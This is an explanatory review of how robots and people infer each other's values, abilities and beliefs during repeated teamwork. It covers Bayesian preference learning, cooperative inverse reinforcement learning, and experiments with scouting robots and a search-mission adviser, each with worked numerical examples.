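# How people and robots learn each other's values, abilities and limits over repeated teamwork

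## What a robot and a person need to know about each other

Human–robot teaming is the branch of robotics in which a person and a robot must coordinate to finish a shared task. For a long time this rarely came up in industry because robots worked in their own areas of the factory floor, as most still did when Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2020) wrote *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming*. When a robot works beside the same person day after day, each can learn what the other wants and can do, and use that knowledge on the next job. Researchers who study repeated teamwork want to know how partners learn this and whether it makes them a better team.

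Suppose Marta shares a flat with a one-armed mobile robot. Over a week they cook for guests, wash up, put away groceries and carry boxes down to the cellar. When they cook, the robot has to work out that Marta is making soup and not stew. This is the goal of a single task, and it lasts only until the soup is served. With time, the robot may also notice that she takes the long way round with anything hot and would rather finish late than spill. This is a lasting priority that applies to the boxes as much as to the soup. She also never lifts the big pot when it is full, which seems to reflect her abilities.

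A single observation of a person can have several explanations, each calling for different help. If Marta leaves a full pot on the stove, she may want it there for a second helping, and the robot should leave it alone. She may dislike carrying hot things, and the robot should move it once it has cooled. Or she may be unable to lift it, and the robot should move it now. A preference is what someone would choose among the things they are able to do, so a robot that is wrong about Marta's abilities will misread her preferences too.

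Marta has to work out the same things about the robot. She needs to know whether the arm swinging towards the sink is going for the sponge or the knife, whether the robot puts speed ahead of care, and whether its gripper can hold a wet glass. If she overrates the gripper, glasses get broken, while underrating it means she does washing-up the robot could have done. Her calibration is how closely her beliefs about what the robot can do match what it can actually do.

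### Models of each other

Lemaignan, Dillenbourg and Braboszcz (2015), in *Mutual Modelling in Robotics*, define mutual modelling as "the reciprocal ability to establish a mental model of the other". They use a notation from Dillenbourg's earlier work on students who learn together, in which M(A, B, X) means "A knows that B knows X" and M°(A, B, X) is how accurate A is about this. If X is the fact that the cellar light is broken, M°(robot, Marta, X) measures how well the robot judges whether Marta knows about the light, and M°(Marta, robot, X) measures how well Marta judges whether the robot knows. The two values can differ, and Dillenbourg's symmetry question is whether one partner's accuracy correlates with the other's. The notation covers only knowledge. Lemaignan and colleagues also count goals, feelings and moods as part of mutual modelling, and robotics needs to cover at least goals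 and abilities as well as knowledge.

How accurate the models must be depends on the job. In Lemaignan and colleagues' example, two surgeons need only a loose understanding when they chat about friends, but a precise one when they decide which operation to perform on which patient. Reaching a precise understanding takes effort, and it is sometimes easier to let a misunderstanding happen and then repair it.

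A first-order model is what one partner believes about the other, such as "she cannot lift this box". A second-order model is what one partner thinks the other believes about them, such as "she thinks I can lift this box". Second-order models matter most when the other partner's belief is false. If Marta wrongly thinks the robot can take a heavy box down the cellar stairs, she will hand it over and walk off. A robot with only a first-order model has no reason to warn her, because it doesn't track what she believes about it.

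*Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) compares several ways for a robot to get a second-order model. The robot can ask the person, which is intrusive. It can simulate what the person must have concluded from watching it, but this requires knowing what they saw and what they believed at the start. Or it can infer the person's model of it from their movements. Someone walking past a robot arm that is packing a box will pass close to it if they are sure the arm will stay near the box, and keep their distance if they are not. In an online study with 102 participants, Brooks and Szafir found that such movements carry information about the person's model of a virtual robot, though the inference is noisy. Their method assumes that the person's model stays fixed during the encounter, which is reasonable for a walk past an arm but plainly false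 over a week of chores.

This nesting could go on forever ("she thinks that I think that she thinks..."). Jacq, Johal and colleagues (2016) stop at the second order in *Cognitive Architecture for Mutual Modelling*, mainly because a robot could hardly process higher levels in real time. Their robot plays a pupil whom a child teaches to write. Two orders are enough for it to respond when the child misunderstands a gesture. If the robot points at an object and the child looks at the robot's hand instead, the robot lowers its estimate that the child understood and can then point again with more exaggeration.

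Psychologists who study human teams have collected far more data on a related idea, the shared mental model. A mental model is the simplified picture that someone uses to describe, explain and predict part of the world. Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed in 1993 that teams do better when their members' models agree, since each member can then predict what the others will do and need. They distinguished models of the task, the equipment, the teammates and the way the team interacts. Unlike mutual modelling, which each partner does individually, a shared mental model is a relation between partners, so a robot with a detailed file on Marta does not yet share a model with her. Someone would have to check that both give the same answers to questions such as "Can the robot reach the top shelf?" *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, criticises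 two robotics projects for treating a shared model as something that one teammate can own. Marta and the robot could also agree about the shelf and both be wrong, so many team researchers measure the accuracy of the models as well as their similarity.

Solid evidence from human teams links shared knowledge to performance, though the link is moderate. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), 56 pairs of students flew missions in a combat flight simulation. Pairs whose models of the task and of the team were more alike went on to work together better and perform better. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, pooled 107 studies and found a correlation of 0.35 between performance and team cognition, which they define as shared models plus knowledge of who knows what. That correlation corresponds to about an eighth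 of the variation in performance. They had expected a stronger link in new teams than in teams with a history together, but found no meaningful difference. This suggests that, at least among people, such knowledge still matters after a team has worked together for a long time.

The shared-model idea has less support in human–AI teams. The 2022 review found no version of it with a quantitative link to these teams' performance. The one-sided version has more support. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), earlier studies had found that teams tend to perform better when the person has a more accurate view of the AI partner.

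### From choices to beliefs

To put priorities into a form that a program can use, roboticists score outcomes. They list the features of an outcome that might matter, give each a number for how much it counts for the person, and add up:

$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

Here ξ is the whole path the robot takes through the task, each φ is the amount of one feature along that path, and each w is a reward weight. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The features include distance to a laptop, distance to the person and how upright the cup stays.

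The score can also separate lasting priorities from the goal of the current task. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) treats the total reward in any task as the sum of a personal part, which is the same in every task, and a task-specific part. In its driving example, the task-specific part rewards a car for getting into a parking space, and the personal part covers courtesy to other drivers. A car that ignores the personal part may park neatly but block in the cars next to it.

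The robot has to infer Marta's weights from her choices, and people do not always choose the option they would rate highest. The usual assumption is noisily rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the option's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. The weighted sum and this choice rule are both still standard in robotics, for instance in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026).

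Suppose Marta can carry hot soup by a safe route, which scores 1 for safety and 0 for speed, or by a fast route, which scores 0 for safety and 1 for speed. The robot considers two hypotheses. A "careful" Marta has weights of 2 for safety and 0.6 for speed. A "fast" Marta has weights of 0.6 for safety and 1.45 for speed. Under the choice rule with β = 1, the careful Marta takes the safe route with probability 0.8 and the fast Marta takes it with probability 0.3.

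The robot's belief is a probability distribution over these hypotheses. It starts at 0.5 each. Then Marta takes the safe route, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{safe}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

The new belief becomes the starting point for the next observation. If she takes the safe route again, the probability of "careful" rises to 0.88, and a third safe trip raises it to 0.95. If she takes the fast route on the third trip instead, it falls to 0.67. The same calculation works for a goal or an ability, with different hypotheses in place of "careful" and "fast".

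The answer depends on β, which the robot usually has to guess. If the robot had assumed β = 3, a single safe trip would have moved its belief from 0.5 to 0.93, with no more evidence than before. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that setting β too high, and so treating people as more consistent than they are, is especially harmful when a robot infers rewards.

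The choice rule also faces deeper objections. *LESS is More* (Bobu and Scobee, 2020) points out that the rule comes from econometrics, where people choose among a few distinct options, whereas a robot arm can move along infinitely many paths that differ only slightly. It proposes a rule that accounts for the distances between paths. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that random noise cannot cover all the ways people fall short of their own aims. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats the case of someone who is still learning what is rewarding. If Marta moved in last week, her long detours may only mean that she doesn't yet know how safe the short route is.

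The standard model for choosing actions based on a belief is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It lists the situations the pair could be in, including the hidden part (here, whether Marta is careful or fast), and the actions open to the robot. It also specifies how each action is likely to change the situation, what the robot is likely to observe afterwards, and how good each outcome is. "Markov" means that the current situation, including the hidden part, contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Since the robot cannot see the true situation, it chooses an action based on its belief, updates the belief after each observation, and chooses again. A solution to a POMDP is a rule that gives an action for every possible belief and takes later steps into account.

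Those later steps can change what the robot should do now. Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.73 that Marta wants the "careful" style. Each trip in the wrong style takes a minute of her time in waiting or mopping, and asking her which style she wants also takes a minute. If the robot guesses "careful", she loses an average of 0.27 minutes per trip. Guessing therefore wastes less time than asking for a single trip, but asking is better for four or more if the robot would learn nothing from the trips themselves. Marta faces the same trade-off when she decides whether to stop on Monday and show the robot how she likes things done. Tabrez and colleagues describe a formal game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. In its solutions, the person actively teaches and the robot actively learns.

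### Repeating a task and meeting a new one

Repetition lets evidence accumulate and gives the team time to benefit from a question or a lesson, but it can also entrench a wrong model. After ten safe trips, the robot is almost certain that Marta is careful. If her priorities then changed and she became the "fast" Marta, the robot would need eight fast trips in a row before it considered "fast" more likely. Since a fast Marta still takes the safe route three times in ten, the switch would take about seventeen trips on average. The robot is updating correctly under its built-in assumption that Marta never changes.

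Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, describe the same problem in office work with AI agents. Plans and notes stay in a shared repository while their significance changes, so a team repeatedly builds an understanding, acts on it, drifts apart and has to rebuild it. Their framework rests on three illustrative cases, and they have not yet tested it on new ones. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024) recounts that people partly guard against drift by changing plans or talking to their teammate when they suspect their own model is out of date. A robot does this only if its designers have given it a way to detect that its model may be out of date.

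More data does not fix every error, either. People who teach a robot pay attention to some features and neglect others. Merker and colleagues note that the robot's belief about the neglected features can then be misleading, not just vague. If Marta never thinks about the laptop when she carries coffee, the robot will not learn how much she cares about it from ten more cups.

The robot's partner is also learning. Researchers often call it co-learning when person and robot both change how they work, though Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* that the literature sometimes uses "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. Marta may take the safe route on Friday because the robot blocked the fast one on Thursday. In that case, her choice is as much evidence about the robot as about her.

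How much the robot learns also depends on which tasks the pair repeats. Suppose the safe route avoids both a slippery rug and the corner where a child plays. However often Marta carries soup along it, the robot cannot tell which of the two she is avoiding. This does no harm while they carry soup in the same kitchen, because the robot can copy her. But when they carry boxes past a rug with no child in sight, the robot has to guess whether she would avoid the rug.

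Amin and colleagues formalise this mathematically. A robot cannot determine the personal part of the reward by watching one task, because infinitely many reward functions would produce the same behaviour. If later tasks are similar, the robot learns little but still does well. On an unfamiliar task it is likely to make a mistake, which gives it new information about the reward. In their setting, the person steps in only when the robot's plan is clearly worse than the person's own, and then demonstrates the best behaviour. If the personal reward has d unknown weights and the person tolerates losses of up to ε, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes in total, regardless of the tasks and their order. The guarantee requires that the person's priorities never change and that every demonstration is optimal.

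Abilities raise the same difficulty. If the robot sees Marta lift a full pot from the stove ten times, it learns that she can lift the pot, but almost nothing about whether she can reach the top shelf. To predict one from the other, it needs an assumption about what the two tasks have in common. An experiment in which a person and a robot carry the same table again and again tests whether knowledge accumulates. If the robot also has to use in the kitchen what it learned while tidying, the experiment tests its assumption about what the tasks share as well.

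## Scouting robots and their commander: inferring values in both directions

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022, *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*) ran an experiment that measured both how well robots learned a person's priorities and how well the person could tell what the robots had learned. The robots were simulated scouts in a browser game, and the participants were students at two Californian universities.

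### The mission

A commander and three scouts must find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles. Some tiles hold bombs, and the scouts see what is on a tile only when they come close. The team can also pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold bricks. These goals compete, since a detour for gold takes time. Each goal has a percentage weight for how much it matters, and the four weights add up to 100. Yuan and colleagues wrote seven sets of weights. Four have one dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and one gives weight to every goal except collecting gold.

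The commander receives one of the seven sets of weights at the start, and the scouts never see it. In each round, every scout proposes a route and follows it if the commander accepts. If the commander rejects it, the scout makes a new plan from its updated estimate of the weights and carries that out without asking again. If the scouts could keep proposing routes until the commander accepted one, the commander would in effect be controlling them remotely. Games lasted about 16 rounds on average, so the scouts had to learn the weights from fewer than 50 yes-or-no answers.

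### Learning from a yes or a no

The scouts start with a weight of 25% on each goal. They assume that the commander makes a noisily rational choice, here between including the proposed route in the plan and leaving it out:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot f_{\text{with}})}{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot f_{\text{with}}) + \exp(\beta\, w \cdot f_{\text{without}})}$$

Here w is the set of four weights, and the two f's describe how far the team would get on each goal with and without the proposed route. After each answer, the scouts shift their estimate of w a small step in the direction that makes that answer more probable. They keep only this one estimate, unlike the robot that held separate probabilities for "careful Marta" and "fast Marta".

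Suppose a scout proposes a detour that would gain one unit on devices and lose one unit on time. With equal weights the two effects cancel, so the scouts estimate a 0.5 probability that the commander will accept. If the commander says no, then with β = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the scouts raise the weight on time from 0.25 to 0.30 and lower the weight on devices from 0.25 to 0.20.

Besides taking each answer literally, as a verdict on a route, the scouts interpret it as a lesson. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, and a commander who wants to teach will pick the one that moves the scouts' estimate closest to the true weights. The scouts therefore compare the answers they got with those they might have got, and adjust their estimate further in the direction of the difference. Yuan and colleagues compare this to hearing someone say they like warm coffee. The listener concludes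 that they don't like it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot".

The scouts would need the true weights to work out which answers would teach best, but those weights are what they are trying to learn. They use the result of their literal update instead. The calculation also assumes that the commander knows the scouts' current estimate and how they revise it.

### Choosing what to explain

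Yuan and colleagues have the scouts propose the routes that look best under the current estimate of the commander's values. If bombs matter to the commander and all three routes ignore them, the commander can see that the estimate is off. The scouts would usually learn more by proposing routes they are unsure about, but that would make them seem unreliable and hide what they have learned so far.

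The program builds explanations by filling templates with the scouts' current estimates. For example, a template may compare the route with an alternative or name its target. After each round, the commander rates the latest proposals and explanations. The program models the commander's taste in explanations as a hidden state that can change from round to round. It updates its estimate of that state from the ratings and picks the template that fits best. It also shortens points it has made before. This shortening is based on research on apes, in which two animals that interact often can turn a full movement into a brief signal.

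A satisfaction rating shows what the commander finds helpful, not what the commander thinks the scouts' weights are. Yuan and colleagues also had the commander estimate those weights with sliders every second round. They kept the answers for their analysis, and the scouts never used them.

### How well each side understood the other

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups, which differed only in what came with each proposal. Of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, the researchers excluded 19 for failing an attention check during the game and 13 more because their alignment scores were outliers. That left 135, or 45 per group. Because the researchers removed outliers on the outcome they were measuring, ordinary users would probably vary more than the published results suggest.

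Both measures use Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. One measure compares the scouts' estimate with the true weights. The other compares the user's slider settings with the scouts' estimate at that moment, which tests the user's second-order model.

| Group | What came with each proposal | Scouts' estimate against true weights (τ) | When users' estimate of the scouts levelled off | Average playing time |
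|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | A description of the route | 0.2 | No improvement | 20.8 min |
| Brief explanation | One sentence on the route's main benefit | 0.4 | 75% of the game | 22.5 min |
| Full explanation | Benefits, costs and changes in the scouts' weights | 0.5 | 50% of the game | 32.3 min |

BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, an account of the study from a Beijing institute that took part in it, reports that the robots became aligned a quarter of the way into the game and the users about halfway. The paper supports the first figure for all three groups, but only in the sense that the scouts' estimates had stopped improving by then, after about four rounds, though they were still not accurate. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.5 means that the scouts correctly ordered about three quarters of the six possible pairs of the four goals. A τ of 0.2 means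 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Since τ measures only order, it also does not show whether the scouts knew that one goal mattered slightly more than another or ten times as much.

The halfway figure holds only for people who received full explanations. People who received brief explanations needed three quarters of the game. People who saw only proposals were no better at judging the scouts' weights at the end, after about fifteen rounds, than at the beginning.

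All the scouts used the same inference, so the gap between groups in the first measure must come from the commanders' answers. People who knew why a scout wanted to go somewhere gave answers that taught it more. Full explanations did not make the answers more useful to the scouts than brief ones did, even though they gave people a clearly better picture of the scouts and took ten minutes longer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have overloaded people already busy with the map, or that eight possible replies may be too few for a finer understanding to make a difference.

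The groups did not differ in how much they trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues left the effect of alignment on task performance for later work. They also did not include a group whose scouts took answers only literally, so the experiment with people does not show how much the extra inference about teaching contributed.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the general theory behind this kind of exchange. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the behaviour of someone who acts as if unobserved. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). This reward depends on the situation s, their actions a_H and a_R, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ.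 The robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ, and the human knows that distribution too. Both players have a reason to teach or learn without being explicitly instructed to, because both receive more reward when the robot is better informed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, while one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she favours staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values both almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is better only because of what the robot learns from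 it, since she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

In theory the best pair of strategies follows from solving a POMDP whose hidden part includes θ. That solution assumes that both players are perfectly rational and can agree on their strategies beforehand. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the perfect human with a noisy one:

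$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b_R, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big)$$

Here b_R is the robot's belief about θ, β is the rationality coefficient, and Q is the best total result the team can expect after these actions. The human is pedagogic because Q includes the effect of her action on the robot's belief. The robot is pragmatic because it uses the same formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and so interprets her action as the choice of someone who knows that the robot is learning.

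Their example is a kitchen. The human wants soup, which has no spinach in it, but the robot thinks she is making salad, which does. At one point she simply waits. To put numbers on it, suppose the robot gives soup a probability of 0.2. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe. If she would then be as likely to wait for one dish as for the other, waiting carries no information and the robot stays at 0.2. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used her turn to add spinach. If she would wait with probability 0.9 for soup and 0.1 for salad, its belief in soup rises to

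$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

Fisac and colleagues calculate that, with four recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic-pragmatic pair cooks the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the conventional pair. At β = 1, the human's choices are so erratic that the figures are 29% and 24%. In these calculations, the human follows the formula that the robot assumes, so the results show what the pair could gain if people behaved that way.

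Real people may not be trying to teach the robot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who wants to teach it that grass is fine will deliberately walk on the grass. A pragmatic robot, which assumes that people are teaching it, therefore concludes from seeing a person on the pavement that grass is forbidden, when the person may just have happened to take the pavement. Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with shared payoffs, a pragmatic robot with a literal human, who isn't trying to teach, does no better than a literal robot, which doesn't assume teaching, with a pedagogic human. They also tested both kinds of robot on demonstrations by 60 people, some of whom knew that a learner would see what they did. The literal robot was at least as accurate as the pragmatic one even with the people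 who were trying to teach. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70% of those people better than the literal model did.

This result matters for the scouts, whose inference also assumes a teaching commander. However, a literal robot has its own weakness. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider two shapes made of four blocks. At the third block, shape A requires a block at the side, while shape B allows one at the side or on top. If a literal robot gives A a probability of b and sees the person place a block at the side, that probability rises to at most 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 0.2, it reaches 0.33, so the robot still finishes shape B, and nothing the person can do on that turn would prevent it. A pragmatic robot can raise the probability further because it expects someone who wanted B to show it by placing the block on top. Lazarski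 and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes a pragmatic robot easier to correct even when its model of the person is inaccurate. They support this with proofs and the block example, but the evidence from people's actual demonstrations still favours the literal robot.

### When people cannot see what the robot believes

Fisac and colleagues' formula includes the robot's belief, b_R, so the human has to know that belief to decide what to teach. They acknowledge that she cannot observe it, and assume that she infers it from the robot's actions, with her errors counted as part of the noise. Yuan and colleagues' proposal-only group gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because those participants saw everything their scouts did and still got no better at judging what the scouts had learned.

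Li, Shi and colleagues make the same objection in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (AAAI 2026) and add the human's estimate of the robot's belief to the model. This estimate, b_H(b_R), replaces b_R in the formula for her choices. They update it with a particle filter, which represents uncertainty as a set of concrete guesses called particles. Here, each of the 100 particles is one complete belief that the robot might hold.

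At each step, every particle first changes as the robot's belief would have changed after the last pair of actions. Then the robot acts, and each particle i gets a new weight:

$$\omega^{(t,i)} = \pi_R\big(a_R^{(t)} \mid s^{(t)}, \tilde{b}_R^{(t,i)}\big)\, \omega^{(t-1,i)}$$

In words, the new weight is the old weight times the probability that a robot with this belief would have done what the robot just did. Finally, the filter draws 100 new particles, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low weights. Suppose the particles are spread evenly between "certainly salad" and "certainly soup", and the robot reaches for spinach whenever it thinks salad is more likely. When it reaches for spinach, the 50 particles on the soup side drop out and the filter copies the rest, so the average belief in soup across the particles falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The human now knows that the robot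 needs correcting and roughly how much.

The published formula for turning the particles back into a single estimate multiplies the old estimate by a probability that is the same for every θ, which would leave the estimate unchanged after normalising. Averaging the particles, as in the spinach example, would avoid this. A larger problem is that the robot cannot observe b_H(b_R) either. Li and colleagues have it substitute its own belief when it interprets the human's actions, on the grounds that the two will eventually agree. The robot therefore still assumes that she knows its belief, and only the human's half of the model drops that assumption. Her half requires her to know the robot's decision rule and how it updates its beliefs.

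The robot worked only with simulated humans, who chose according to the formula, in a kitchen task and on a grid with rewards at various points. Li and colleagues compared their method with three others, including one that allows for noisy humans but leaves out their estimate of the robot's belief. In the kitchen task, their robot ended up with the most confidence in the human's true preference, averaged over ten runs. It also earned the highest reward in the larger kitchens, with eight or ten recipes.

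They then varied the rationality coefficient, β, with the human and robot starting from different beliefs. At β = 0.5 the human acted so randomly that the beliefs never settled. The human's estimate came to match the robot's belief after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. The robot, however, learned the human's true preference better at β = 5 than at β = 10. Li and colleagues infer that a highly rational human is worse at producing actions that teach the robot. A person can therefore know exactly what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong about the person's preference. The fastest simulated pair needed about 80 steps, while Yuan and colleagues' commanders had about 16 rounds.

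Some evidence suggests that a particle filter can help with real people if the robot also checks its guesses. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) had a simulated robot teach people its own reward weights. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, a viewer can conclude that its penalty for mud is at least as large as its penalty for two steps. Each particle is a set of weights that the viewer might have in mind. The robot asks the viewer to predict its path, uses wrong answers to correct the particles, and chooses its next demonstration based on them. The researchers recruited 206 people and compared this method with a fixed series of demonstrations of similar length. In new environments, the paths predicted by the group the robot had tested fell short of the best path by 43% less than the other group's.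 The tested group also received feedback and extra practice, so the improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone. Still, this robot used people's answers about its priorities, which the scouts ignored.

Another approach is to learn from data how people act around an assistant, without modelling what they think it believes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this for building houses in the video game Minecraft. The task had more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier work on similar problems had fewer than 20. The model predicts a player's next action from only the state of the building and the goal. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's actions from 200 to 158, and the pair finished more of the house. It also significantly reduced how many actions real players needed. The assistant learned from corrections too. When a player broke one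 block of a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

### One mission at a time

Each participant in Yuan and colleagues' study played a single game, with weights the researchers had assigned. The study therefore shows that scouts can learn part of a person's instructions within a few rounds. It cannot show that they learned anything lasting about the person, because the weights were part of the mission. Yuan made the same point in BIGAI's account, saying that "value alignment happens in the context of a single task". The team proposed that later studies gather evidence over several games with different maps and weights, and use it to replace their general model of users with one fitted to each person.

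Theorists have also begun to study repeated interaction. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to each learn a near-optimal strategy as they interact repeatedly. The methods improve a kind of code, which sets the action the human takes for each thing she might want and the assistant's response to each action. Marta and her robot could use such a code to settle what it means when she waits, but the robot could not use it to work out what she cares about in a job it has never seen.

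## Search missions with a robot adviser: does learning a person's values help?

Yuan and colleagues could check what their scouts had learned because they had assigned the commander's weights themselves. Marta, however, has her own weights, and the robot has whatever weights its designers gave it. Neither set is the true one, so alignment can only mean that the robot's weights match hers. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested whether such a match makes people trust a robot more and helps the team do better, which earlier work had mostly assumed.

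### Health against time

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) ran two experiments with a game in which the player is a soldier searching 40 sites in a town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reports the probability of a threat. A robot adviser then recommends either sending for an armoured vehicle or going in without it, and the player decides. The vehicle takes about 15 seconds to deploy, but a player who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. The adviser has some advance information about the threats that the player lacks, so its advice could be worth following.

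Player and adviser both score outcomes by a weighted sum of two costs, lost health and lost time, and the two weights add up to 1. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, also simulated the mission, with a cost of 10 for an unprotected encounter and 10 for deploying the vehicle. If w is the weight on health and p is the probability of a threat, going in unprotected costs 10wp on average and using the vehicle costs 10(1 − w). The vehicle is therefore worth the wait when

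$$p > \frac{1-w}{w}$$

Someone with a health weight of 0.8 should use the vehicle whenever the probability of a threat is above 25%. At a weight of 0.6 the threshold is 67%, and at 0.5 using it is never worthwhile. Two people given the same 50% reading can therefore make opposite choices without either misjudging the danger.

### What the adviser learns from a choice

The adviser's model of the player combines trust with noisily rational choice. With probability t, the player's current level of trust, the player simply does what the adviser recommends. Otherwise they choose for themselves, and q is the probability that they would pick the recommended action on their own:

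$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,q \qquad\qquad P(\text{reject}) = (1-t)(1-q)$$

The adviser learns the health weight through Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. After each choice, it uses Bayes' rule to update a probability distribution over weights from 0 to 1 and takes the mean as its estimate.

Suppose the adviser considers only two possible health weights, 0.8 and 0.5, and finds them equally likely. The drone reports a 50% threat, and the adviser recommends going in without the vehicle. With the simulation's costs and a rationality coefficient of 1, a player with a weight of 0.8 would choose to go in without the vehicle on their own with probability 0.12, and a player with a weight of 0.5 would do so with probability 0.92. If the player refuses, the adviser's belief in 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.92. The level of trust makes no difference here because the factor (1 − t) is the same for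 both weights and cancels.

If the player accepts, the adviser learns less about their values the more they trust it, because a trusting player would probably have gone along anyway. The belief in 0.8 falls to 0.24 at t = 0.2, but only to 0.46 at t = 0.8.

The adviser also has to predict how trust will change. The model keeps one running total for successes, S, and one for failures, F, and average trust is S/(S + F). A recommendation counts as a success if, given what was actually in the building, it left the player at least as well off as the alternative would have, judged by the player's own weights. With S = 3 and F = 2, trust is 0.6. If each success adds 1 to S and each failure adds 2 to F, a success raises trust to 0.67 and a failure lowers it to 0.43. The starting totals and step sizes differ from person to person.

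The adviser chooses its advice by solving a Markov decision process, a simpler version of a POMDP in which nothing is hidden. The state is the player's trust. Advice that lowers the player's trust now makes them less likely to follow its advice at later sites, and the adviser accounts for this when it maximises its own weighted score.

### Three advisers, two starting points

Each participant played three missions, one with each of three advisers, in a balanced order. The *non-learner* assumes the player shares its weights. The *non-adaptive learner* estimates the player's weights and uses them to predict trust and choices, but it still gives the advice that is best under its own weights. The *adaptive learner* estimates the player's weights and adopts them. After every site, players rated their trust on a slider.

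The two experiments differed in the starting estimate. In one, with 30 students, Bhat and Shi started the learning from health-leaning weights they had estimated from earlier players of the same game. In the other, with 24 students, they treated all weights as equally likely at the start.

| Starting estimate | Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
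| Informed | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Informed | Sites where player followed advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed | Intention to rely on the adviser (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Informed | Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Informed | Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Uniform | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uniform | Sites where player followed advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
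| Uniform | Intention to rely on the adviser (1 to 7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Uniform | Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Uniform | Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform start, the adaptive learner scored clearly higher than the other advisers on trust, agreement and intention to rely. Workload was also lower with it, and players felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better, but their actual performance did not differ significantly between advisers. The non-adaptive learner, which estimated the player's weights without acting on them, scored about the same as the adviser that learned nothing.

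With the informed start, the advantage disappeared. Trust, agreement, workload and performance did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was that players were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner in future than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it harder to predict. That may be right, but with seven measures, a single difference of this size could also be due to chance.

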